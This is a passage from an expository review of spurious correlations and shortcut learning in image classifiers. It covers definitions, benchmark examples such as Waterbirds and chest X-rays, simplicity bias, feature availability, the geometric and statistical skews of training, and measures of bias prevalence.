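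These results give good reason to doubt that the training method reliably removes a bias, but they do not settle whether instability is the right criterion for calling a correlation a bias. The method also requires a record of which environment each image comes from, which most image datasets lack.

### Relevance to the task

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines spurious correlations relative to a task. The task is to predict some features of the data, the targets, from other features, the inputs. An input feature is relevant if people consider it part of the intended way of solving the task. A correlation between a target and an input feature that isn't relevant is spurious. The definition requires no minimum correlation strength, causal model or second environment.

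The survey calls spurious correlations world-induced if they come from the world itself and sampling-induced if they come from how the images were collected. It regards sampling-induced correlations as generally spurious. These include deliberate distortions, as when an attacker adds a small coloured patch to some images and changes their labels so that the patch later controls the classifier's output. Whether a world-induced correlation is spurious depends on the task. Waterbirds has elements of both, since the link between bird and habitat is natural but Sagawa and colleagues chose its strength.

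On this basis, the survey objects to the definition by Ye and colleagues, which requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label and to occur with more than one label. The survey points out that a correlation of one can still be spurious, and that a correlation's strength should not determine whether it is spurious. The objection is sound, because if every 0 in a training set is red and every red image is a 0, redness occurs with only one label and falls outside the definition, even though this is the case in which a network least needs to learn shape to fit the training data. Ye and colleagues may have meant that the attribute does not predict the label in general, which would be a claim about stability.

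A correlation that never changes can still be irrelevant to the task. If all waterbirds lived on water and no other birds did, a classifier that looked only for water would never make a mistake, but it would not be recognising birds. This makes no difference for sorting photographs, but a biologist who wants to know which features distinguish the birds would learn nothing from the classifier.

Relevance has no independent test. Causal claims and predictions about new environments can turn out to be wrong, but "relevant" here means relevant to the intended solution, and identifying that solution takes the same human judgement that Geirhos and colleagues relied on. The definition makes explicit where that judgement is needed but gives no guidance on how to make it.

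### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Bell and Wang studied the reasons researchers give for calling a correlation spurious. They searched the Semantic Scholar database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a freely available PDF. In a random sample of 200, they found 49 relevant papers, and they added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Both coded these 65 papers and agreed on a set of categories. They then applied the categories to the other 513 search results, of which 222 were relevant, for a final sample of 287 papers.

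They found four main ways of explaining why a correlation is undesirable, which they call pragmatic frames. A paper could use more than one.

| Frame | The model should use correlations that… | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold for unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
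| Human-likeness | a human would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |

Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition. The exact shares deserve some caution because the sample includes work on language as well as images, and assigning a paper to a frame requires interpretation. But a few doubtful cases could not close the gap between 12 and 126. Most researchers who write about spurious correlations do not use "spurious" in its statistical sense.

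Bell and Wang criticise each frame for leaving something unspecified. Relevance depends on the label set. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes a picture of a person holding a fish, labelled "tench". Only the fish is relevant to that label, although the person is just as much the subject of the photograph. Researchers who appeal to generalizability rarely say which new data they mean, and no correlation holds in every possible distribution. The human-likeness frame depends on a settled account of human vision, yet some findings about visual perception differ between societies. It also conflicts with the aim of building systems that outperform people.

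Whether a correlation is harmful depends on which outcomes someone wants to prevent. Most nurses are women, so an image generator that always shows nurses as women follows a real and stable correlation but may still reinforce a stereotype. Bell and Wang suggest that researchers call the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA spurious because gender is a protected attribute, even though using gender to predict hair colour is unlikely to do much representational harm.

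### The metal token in chest X-rays

Bell and Wang introduce their frames with the pneumonia detector described earlier, from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A network trained to identify the source of an image was correct for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied partly on the metal token, which technicians place on the patient in a slightly different position at each hospital.

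Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above one without it (0.5 is chance). A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the two training sources were tested separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its high combined score must therefore have come partly from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

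The Indiana result is uncertain because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, but a further experiment supports the same explanation. Zech and colleagues built training sets with a fixed overall rate of pneumonia and varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. A network trained with pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other scored higher than a network trained on equal rates when tested on new images from those hospitals, but not when tested on images from Indiana.

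The experiments are good evidence that the pneumonia network used information about which hospital an image came from, but it could have recognised the hospital by signs other than the token. Zech and colleagues made their heatmaps of influential image regions for the network that identified hospitals, not for the pneumonia network. The token's role is therefore less certain than many accounts suggest. Bell and Wang, for example, describe the token as something that the pneumonia model learned to detect.

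If the pneumonia network did use the token, the frames give different reasons for objecting:

- *Relevance.* The token is not part of the lungs, so it is irrelevant to a task defined as finding signs of disease. If the task is to estimate a patient's risk, the hospital is useful information, and the token is an odd but effective way of getting it.
- *Generalizability.* The clue works for new patients at the same two hospitals and loses its value in Indiana. The objection applies only if someone plans to use the network elsewhere, or if the rates at the two hospitals change.
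- *Human-likeness.* A radiologist would not diagnose pneumonia from a metal token, though a doctor might well consider how common the disease is at the hospital.
- *Harmfulness.* A network that associates NIH with healthy lungs may give a sick patient there too low a score. This could happen even in a test set where the network's overall score is excellent.

The statistical sense adds a fifth reason: moving the token would not change anyone's health. This is the only reason that does not depend on the network's purpose, but a hospital cannot tell from it whether the network is safe to use.

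### Where the criteria disagree

The causal and stability definitions conflict most clearly over habitat. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats a bird's characteristics as the common cause of where it lives and whether people class it as a waterbird. Putting a crow on a lake does not make it a waterbird, so habitat is spurious in the causal sense. But ducks live near water in most places and will continue to, so habitat is a fairly stable and useful clue in natural photographs. Someone who judges by stability could reasonably let a classifier use it. Bell and Wang similarly note that moonlight could help predict the tides.

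| Clue and label | Cause of the label? | Stable? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and digit class, two-environment Colored MNIST | No, the label determines the colour | No | No |
| Habitat and bird type | No, the bird's characteristics influence both | Largely, in nature | Only if the task is to classify habitats |
| Token and pneumonia | No, the hospital is linked to both | Only while each hospital's rate and habits stay the same | Not for reading lungs, arguably for estimating risk |
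| Moonlight and tides | No, the moon influences both | Yes | Yes, if the aim is only to predict the tides |

This disagreement is hard to see in the Waterbirds benchmark. Its test set removes the correlation between bird type and background, so the background looks unstable there, but Sagawa and colleagues made that change because they regarded the background as irrelevant. Low accuracy on waterbirds on land shows that a network uses the background, but not how often it would fail on ordinary photographs of birds.

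### Aligned and conflicting images under each criterion

The causal criterion helps to decide which attributes can be bias attributes, but it does not separate bias-aligned images from bias-conflicting ones. A test of counterfactual invariance compares versions of the same image rather than different images. Of the ten colour versions of a digit, one is bias-aligned and nine are bias-conflicting, and an invariant network predicts the same class for all ten. A researcher can therefore test a network by changing the colour of a bias-aligned image.

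If bias is defined as an unstable relation, images can be classed as bias-aligned or bias-conflicting only relative to a reference environment. In the test environment of Arjovsky and colleagues, 90% of the images are bias-conflicting under the training pairing, in which red suggests the label 1, but only 10% are under the test environment's own pairing, in which red suggests 0. Pooling environments can remove the categories. If colour were reversed for 10% of the images in one environment and 90% in another of equal size, the pooled data would show no dependence between colour and label, although colour would predict the label well in each environment separately.

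An image with a wrong label can also be bias-aligned. For example, a green 7 with the flipped label 0 is bias-aligned because green is associated with label 0, even though its shape indicates label 1. About 21% of the pooled training images are bias-aligned but mislabelled. An ideal shape-only rule classifies 75% of both the aligned and the conflicting images correctly. With labels this noisy, the difference in accuracy between the two groups is a better sign of reliance on colour than accuracy on conflicting images alone.

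Under the relevance criterion, the task determines which attribute is the target. In Waterbirds, the same 240 images are bias-conflicting whether the task is to name the bird or the habitat, but their correct labels differ. If the task is to name the habitat, a network that relies on the background labels all of them correctly.

In the X-ray data, bias-conflicting images can involve different harms. Mount Sinai and NIH contributed 154,516 images between them. The base-rate rule associates Mount Sinai with pneumonia and NIH with its absence, which makes 29,234 of the images (18.9%) bias-conflicting. In this group, 27,881 images show patients without pneumonia at Mount Sinai, and 1,353 show patients with pneumonia at NIH. Relying on the hospital would tend to cause false alarms for the Mount Sinai patients and missed illness for the NIH patients. A single accuracy figure for all conflicting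 images would mostly reflect the false alarms.

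## Does the harm come from the data or from the learner?

Nam and colleagues swapped the roles of digit and colour, which changed the harm but not the joint table. This is strong evidence that the table alone does not determine how much harm a bias does. But colour in their experiment was both easy to learn and almost perfectly paired with the digit, so the result leaves open how much of the harm comes from each property. Other researchers have varied the two separately. Some gave networks several equally reliable clues and recorded which ones the networks used. Others made the spurious clue no easier to learn than the intended one, so that only the imbalance remained.

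### Several clues with the same joint table

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which several attributes predict the label perfectly. They started from DSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes, and added colour. One training set has three labels, and colour, scale, shape and orientation all match the label. Each attribute therefore has the same joint table with the label, and the conflict ratio is zero. A rule based on any one of these attributes scores 100% on this set.

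To find out which rule a network had learned, the researchers tested it on every combination of attribute values and scored its answers four times, each time treating a different attribute as the target. A network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour is the target and 33.3% when any other attribute is.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% for everything else, while the ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The order hardly varied over ten random initialisations, and when they left colour out, scale took its place. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these fully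 explained their perfect scores on images like the training ones, so the networks must also have used some unlabelled cue.

These results show that attributes with equal tables can cause different amounts of harm. Three very different architectures used the attributes in much the same order, so the order probably depends on the images as well as on the network.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by complexity. For each attribute, they looked for the smallest ResNet20 that could learn it with a training error below 1%. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while orientation defeated even a network with 273,000. They combine this with a theoretical result about networks with randomly chosen parameters, in which the probability of obtaining a function $f$ falls exponentially with its complexity $\tilde{K}(f)$:

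$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. If simple rules occupy more of the parameter space, training is more likely to end at one of them.

As a test, they took networks that used a known attribute, disturbed their parameters and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Colour-based networks returned to colour even after large disturbances, and the others gradually switched to colour. Shape-based networks withstood more disturbance than scale-based ones, even though shape is more complex than scale and the ResNet20 used shape less. Complexity therefore explains why colour comes first and orientation last, but it does not fully explain the order of the attributes between them.

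### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity by the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary. A feature is simple if one threshold separates the classes, for example if all positive examples lie above 0.1 and all negative ones below −0.1. A feature is more complex if the classes alternate along it in bands, since five bands, for example, require four thresholds.

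One of their datasets has 50 features, one with a single threshold and 49 with five bands each. Each feature alone determines the label. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which destroyed its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's area under the precision–recall curve to the chance level of 0.5. Shuffling all 49 complex features left it at 1.0, so the network had ignored them. The result was the same for images of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, where the digit was the simple feature. Murali and colleagues later extended this design.

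Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable than the others by moving 10% of the examples into the gap around zero, where a threshold does no better than chance. The simple feature alone now allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other 49 features still allowed 100%. The networks continued to rely on the simple feature, so in this case simplicity bias hurts accuracy even on new data from the training distribution.

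The extreme form of the effect, in which a network ignores everything but the simplest clue, may be partly a product of the datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Scimeca and colleagues found that a ResNet20 used several attributes at once, which also suggests that the effect is not always so extreme.

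### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Predictivity is a statistical property of the data. Availability is meant to explain why a network uses a feature more than its predictivity justifies.

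They generated data from two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. For a label $y$ of $-1$ or $+1$, the two follow a joint normal distribution with means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. The predictivity of feature $i$ is the probability that its sign matches the label:

$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \operatorname{erf}\big(\mu_i/\sqrt{2}\big)\Big)$$

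A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%. The network does not receive the two numbers directly. Each feature has its own random direction $w_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions, and the input is

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

Raising the amplification $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more prominent in the input without changing how well it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by passing a feature through layers of a random network, which makes the feature harder to recover.

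Some use of the shortcut is justified, because two imperfect clues are usually better than one. If the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, the optimal classifier still gives the shortcut about two fifths of the weight it gives the core feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured reliance in excess of this optimum. They presented each trained model with $n = 900$ combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, spaced evenly on a grid, and compared its decisions $\hat{y}$, coded as 0 or 1, with the signs of the two features:

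$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

Reliance is 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The *shortcut bias* is the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers. It was also much larger in networks with non-linear units than in linear networks, which were close to optimal.

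The same paper offers a theoretical explanation for very wide networks with two layers. It asks how strongly the learned function responds to a small rescaling of each feature. In a linear network the response is the same for both features, whatever their availability. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the difference in response has the same sign as

$$\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 - \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2,$$

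so the network leans towards the feature with the larger product of availability and mean. Taken literally, a shortcut with 85% predictivity would need only 24% more amplification to outweigh a core feature with 90%. The formula indicates the direction of the effect better than its size. It rests on an approximation of the network, and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative.

Hermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 to predict the label from images of a circle and a square, whose colours encoded the two features. The larger the circle was, the more the network relied on it. When the circle was four times as prominent as the square, the network relied on it more than the square, even when the circle's colour was less predictive. The background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does, so its size may be one reason why networks use it.

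On images sampled from Waterbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on aligned images and fell on conflicting ones, far more steeply than for an optimal classifier. They conclude that the background must be more available than the bird. They also changed the images directly, which gives evidence that availability is more than a name for whatever predictivity fails to explain. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on conflicting images. The effect also occurred in networks already trained on ImageNet.

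### Imbalance without an easier clue

In the experiments so far, the shortcut was simpler or more prominent than the core feature, or the core feature did not perfectly predict the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether standard training would still fail without these conditions. They studied tasks in which an *invariant* feature, such as an animal's shape, determines the label perfectly through a linear rule. The spurious feature, such as the background, takes only two values and is independent of the shape among images with the same label.

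In the simplest such task, the invariant feature equals the label, $x_{\text{inv}} = y$. The spurious feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ equals $y$ in a share $p$ of the images, which are bias-aligned, and $-y$ in the rest, which are bias-conflicting. A linear classifier predicts the sign of

$$w_{\text{inv}}x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}x_{\text{sp}}.$$

The margin of an image is this output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. It equals $w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}$ for aligned images and $w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}}$ for conflicting ones. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent with unlimited time approaches the *max-margin classifier*, the one with the smallest $w_{\text{inv}}^2 + w_{\text{sp}}^2$ that gives every training image a margin of at least 1. Here the requirements are

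$$w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1.$$

Adding them gives $w_{\text{inv}} \ge 1$, so the smallest solution is $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$. The share $p$ does not appear in this solution, so one conflicting image per label is enough to give the background zero weight, however many aligned images there are. With no conflicting images, only the requirement for aligned images remains, and both weights become ½.

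So even a very uneven table does no harm in this example. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two properties of real training that the example lacks, and call them geometric and statistical skew.

### Geometric skew

Real images vary in how clearly they show their class. A large group is likely to include some hard cases, such as a cow photographed from an odd angle, while a small group may contain none. Suppose that the hardest aligned image has an invariant feature of size $d$, and the hardest conflicting image one of size $D$, with $D > d$. The requirements become

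$$d\,w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad D\,w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1.$$

Unless $D$ is larger than $d + 2/d$, the smallest weights are those that make both exact equalities:

$$w_{\text{inv}} = \frac{2}{D+d}, \qquad w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{D-d}{D+d}$$

With $d = 0.1$ and $D = 0.4$, the weights are 4 for the invariant feature and 0.6 for the background. Using the invariant feature alone would require a weight of 10, so the background lets the classifier fit the hard aligned images with much smaller weights. But the classifier mislabels a new image with an invariant feature of 0.1 and a conflicting background, because the margin is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$. The invariant feature alone would have classified it correctly.

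Nagarajan and colleagues generalise this to invariant features with many dimensions. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit only the conflicting images from invariant features, divided by the size needed to fit all the images in the same way. In the example $r = d/D$, and the background's weight is $(1-r)/(1+r)$. Their informal theorem, for a spurious feature with values $-1$ and $+1$, is

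$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

The lower bound omits a term that is negligible only when fitting all the images requires large weights. Both bounds are loose (for $r = 0.25$ they allow any value from 0 to 3), but they show how reliance on the background depends on the imbalance. As conflicting images become rarer, $r$ shrinks and the lower bound approaches 1. When conflicting images are as common as aligned ones, $r$ is close to 1 and the upper bound is close to 0.

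The argument assumes that larger datasets need larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this for linear classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they only conjecture that it happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder images.

### Statistical skew

The other skew arises because training stops after a finite time. In the original example with $x_{\text{inv}} = y$, let $u = w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}$ be the margin of the aligned images and $v = w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}}$ that of the conflicting ones. Suppose that gradient descent minimises the exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual logistic loss:

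$$L = p\,e^{-u} + (1-p)\,e^{-v}$$

With very small steps, the two margins grow independently:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-u}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-v}$$

If both weights start at zero, the solutions are $u = \ln(1 + 2pt)$ and $v = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)$. The weights follow from half their sum and half their difference:

$$w_{\text{inv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad w_{\text{sp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}$$

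The background's weight rises towards $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and never falls. The invariant weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically, so the ratio $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{inv}}$ declines extremely slowly. The table gives this ratio, calculated from these formulas, for three shares of aligned images. The time $t$ is roughly the number of training steps multiplied by the step size.

| Aligned images | Start of training | $t = 1$ | $t = 100$ | $t = 10{,}000$ | $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
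|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

At the start of training, all images have the same loss, so each contributes equally to the gradient and the background's weight grows at a rate of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. Later, the losses shrink, and so do the gradients that could correct this early reliance on the background.

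A ratio below 1 means that the classifier still gets conflicting images right, though with a reduced margin. At 99% aligned and $t = 100$, it would fail if the background of a conflicting image were just over 1.5 times as strong as in training. If the background has a strength of $B$ instead of 1 throughout, the early margin of conflicting images is proportional to $1 - (2p-1)B^2$. It is negative when

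$$B^2(2p - 1) > 1,$$

in which case the classifier initially gets every conflicting image wrong.

Fazla and Hashemi's condition for the dominance of the spurious feature, $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$, has the same form. They prove that when it holds, the expected loss early in training is higher than $\ln 2$, the loss of a classifier that has learned nothing, for conflicting images and lower for aligned images. They also found that as a ResNet50 learned Waterbirds, its response to the backgrounds alone grew much faster than its response to the birds alone. Both inequalities multiply imbalance by feature strength, so a strong feature can make up for a weaker correlation and vice versa. The product is zero when the data are perfectly balanced, however strong the feature is.

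### What the duplication experiment isolates

Both skews could affect any network trained on an uneven dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the statistical skew by making two copies of each image, one with an aligned spurious feature and one with a conflicting one. They duplicated the aligned images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones by ten to one. Duplicates add no hard cases, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the uneven set still relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set. This held for a fully connected network on MNIST with an extra image channel that was entirely on or off, and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a coloured line added to each image.

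This is good evidence that imbalance can do harm even when the set of images a network sees stays the same. But the harm also depends on the learner. The geometric skew matters because training favours small weights, and the statistical skew matters because gradient descent corrects early mistakes slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues' full geometric theorem also depends on the scale of the spurious feature, so Hermann and colleagues' theorem about linear networks does not mean that scale is irrelevant to every linear classifier.

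Using the spurious feature can improve a model's predictions as long as the distribution stays the same, so it is not always a mistake by the learner. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's dependence on a spurious feature and its test loss.

Harm can also occur when the joint table of label and bias attribute shows no dependence. In another of Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, regardless of the animal. When every test image was green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They trace this to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which a table of animal against tint would not show. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that even balanced data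 without obvious shortcuts can lead to unequal accuracy, because some groups are harder for a model to learn than others.

### Model size and memorised images

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) kept the data fixed and changed the size of the model. They gave each group equal total weight in the training loss, which should counteract the imbalance in group sizes. They varied the width of a ResNet10 on CelebA and, on Waterbirds, the number of random features computed from the output of a pretrained ResNet18.

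| Dataset | Model | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | narrowest network | 25.6% |
| CelebA | networks large enough to fit every training image | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | models large enough to fit every training image | 42.4% at best |

As models grew, average error fell but worst-group error rose. The large models classified every training image correctly, including the blond men and the waterbirds on land, but did worst on new images from those groups. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as memorising the minority images. A small model cannot memorise them, so it has to find a pattern that fits both them and the majority. A large model can use the spurious attribute for most images and memorise the exceptions, like the rule that combines colour with 900 memorised digits.

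In simulations with 3,000 training examples, increasing model size hurt performance on the worst group only when there were enough bias-aligned examples and the spurious features carried a clear enough signal relative to the core features. Larger models did better on that group when aligned and conflicting examples were equal in number, or when the signal was removed from the spurious features. The simulations therefore support neither a purely statistical explanation nor one that blames large models in general.

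These results apply to training with reweighted groups. Under standard training, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size, so using a small model does not solve the problem by itself. They also found that, for large models, discarding aligned images worked much better than giving more weight to conflicting ones. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

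The two skews may explain this difference. Giving an image more weight is like duplicating it, which reduces the statistical skew but does not change the geometry. Discarding aligned images also removes many of the hard cases that make the background useful to a max-margin classifier.

### Texture or shape

Robert Geirhos and others argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019) that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small filters across an image, rely on texture where people rely on shape. Hermann et al. and Scimeca et al. both cite this preference as a standard example of a shortcut. If it were built into such networks, that would be strong evidence that the harm comes from the learner.

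In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to tests that force a network to choose between conflicting cues, such as a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. They instead suppress shape, texture or colour in a controlled way and measure how much the network depended on the suppressed cue. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape.

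A forced-choice test shows which cue a network follows when cues conflict, while suppression shows which cue it needs when they agree. A network could lose little accuracy when texture is suppressed and still follow texture when an image combines one animal's texture with another's outline. Local shape, such as the edge of an ear, is also different from the outline of the whole animal, which people use. Burgert and colleagues' result is a good reason to stop calling CNNs inherently texture-biased, but it does not show that their vision is similar to ours.

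Both the learner and the data seem to affect the outcome. According to Burgert and colleagues, modern training methods and newer architectures, including vision transformers and the convolutional network ConvNeXt, considerably reduce reliance on local shape. Models for ordinary photographs depend most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A fixed preference of CNNs for one cue would not easily explain these differences between fields, but the fields may differ in how available each cue is as well as in how well it predicts the label.

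Newer networks can still rely on shortcuts. Scimeca and colleagues' vision transformer relied on colour as completely as their fully connected network did, though it was small and trained from scratch on simple drawings. Pretraining does not remove the problem. Hermann and colleagues found that pretrained networks were sensitive to backgrounds, and Fazla and Hashemi report that CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, often scores photographs as similar because of their backgrounds. The older experiments remain good evidence that availability matters, but a ranking of cues from 2019 or 2021 may not hold for a current model.

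### Measuring availability before training

To predict harm from a dataset, a researcher would need a measure of availability that is fixed before training on the biased data and works for more than one architecture. Otherwise, calling a feature "more available" may only mean that the network used it.

Researchers can set a feature's availability directly in synthetic data, by amplifying the feature or adding bands, but not in photographs. Scimeca and colleagues' parameter counts come closer to a direct measure of availability, because they were taken for each attribute on its own, before the networks had to choose between attributes. The counts came from ResNets and also predicted that a fully connected network and a transformer would use colour first, but this is a weak test because there were only four attributes.

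Another candidate measure, which requires no training of the network, is how easily a linear classifier can read a feature from the network's untrained state. According to Hermann and colleagues, Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that when two features are equally predictive, a network usually favours the one that is easier to read in this way. The measure depends on the architecture by design, so it could reveal differences between networks that a single ranking of attributes would hide.

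*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that availability is hard to separate from predictivity. Its measure of availability rose when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the true label, so it partly measures the joint distribution of shortcut and label in the data. On Waterbirds, it also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

A convincing test would measure the availability of many attributes on data where none of them predicts the label, and record the predictions before training begins. Researchers would then pair the attributes at several levels of predictivity and train convolutional networks, transformers and pretrained models on the resulting data. If the same availability ranking predicted reliance in all of them, availability would be a property of the images, and the makers of a dataset could publish it next to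 the joint table. The Deep Sets network of Murali and colleagues is already a clear exception to any universal ranking, because it cannot use the position of a patch, however easily other networks learn it. At least in such cases, an estimate of harm has to specify the network as well as the dataset.

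## Can every image be classed as aligned or conflicting?

Dividing images into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting lets researchers describe how skewed a training set is with one number, the conflict ratio. They can also estimate how much a network relies on the bias attribute from the gap in accuracy between the two categories. Debiasing methods can simply give the conflicting images more weight. In benchmarks such as Colored MNIST, the division is exact.

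The division into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images is exact in datasets whose makers chose a single bias attribute, gave it a few distinct values and paired each value with one label. Photographs that people took for other purposes might meet none of these conditions.

### Attribute values that suggest no label

In CelebA, being a man is a fairly strong clue to hair colour, while being a woman is a weak one. Kuang and colleagues separate such values by their bias magnitude $\rho_a$, the KL divergence introduced earlier. They choose a threshold $\theta$ and call an attribute value biased if its magnitude is higher. The *bias prevalence* of a dataset is the share of images that have a biased value:

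$$B = \{a : \rho_a > \theta\}, \qquad \text{prevalence} = \sum_{a \in B} P(a)$$

A function $g$ gives the label associated with each biased value. An image with attribute value $a$ and label $y$ then belongs to one of three sets:

- bias-aligned, if $a \in B$ and $y = g(a)$
- bias-conflicting, if $a \in B$ and $y \neq g(a)$
- bias-neutral, if $a \notin B$

With a threshold of 0.1 bits, only "man" is a biased value in CelebA, because the magnitude is 0.26 bits for men and 0.04 for women. The group counts give a prevalence of 41.9%. The 66,874 non-blond men are aligned, the 1,387 blond men are conflicting, and all 94,509 women are neutral. This seems more sensible than the base-rate rule, which made non-blond women the largest conflicting group even though they are almost as common as chance would predict. But the result depends on the threshold. At 0.03 bits, women are no longer neutral, and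 the 71,629 non-blond women become conflicting.

Kuang and colleagues found that prevalence was lower in real data than in the usual benchmarks at every threshold they tried. At a threshold of 0.1, it was 1 for the benchmarks and 0.08 for COCO, a large set of internet photographs in which men are associated with skateboards. It was 0.15 for COMPAS, a non-image dataset on the risk that convicted criminals will reoffend.

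These few cases do not show that natural biases usually have low prevalence. In an appendix, Kuang and colleagues plot CelebA with heavy make-up as the target and find the same diagonal pattern as in the benchmarks. Prevalence therefore depends on which pair of attributes a researcher examines, even within one dataset.

### Why high prevalence is hard to get by accident

Kuang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect low prevalence. Both values of a binary attribute can guarantee their labels only if the attribute's proportions match the label's.

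For weaker associations the proportions may differ somewhat. Let $p$ be the share of images with a given label and $s$ the share with the attribute value that suggests it. Kuang and colleagues' simplified score is the rise in the label's probability divided by the largest possible rise. For the score to exceed $\theta$, the label's probability given the attribute value must exceed $p + \theta(1-p)$. But it cannot exceed $p/s$, because images with both properties cannot outnumber images with the label. The same argument for the other attribute value gives a lower limit, so

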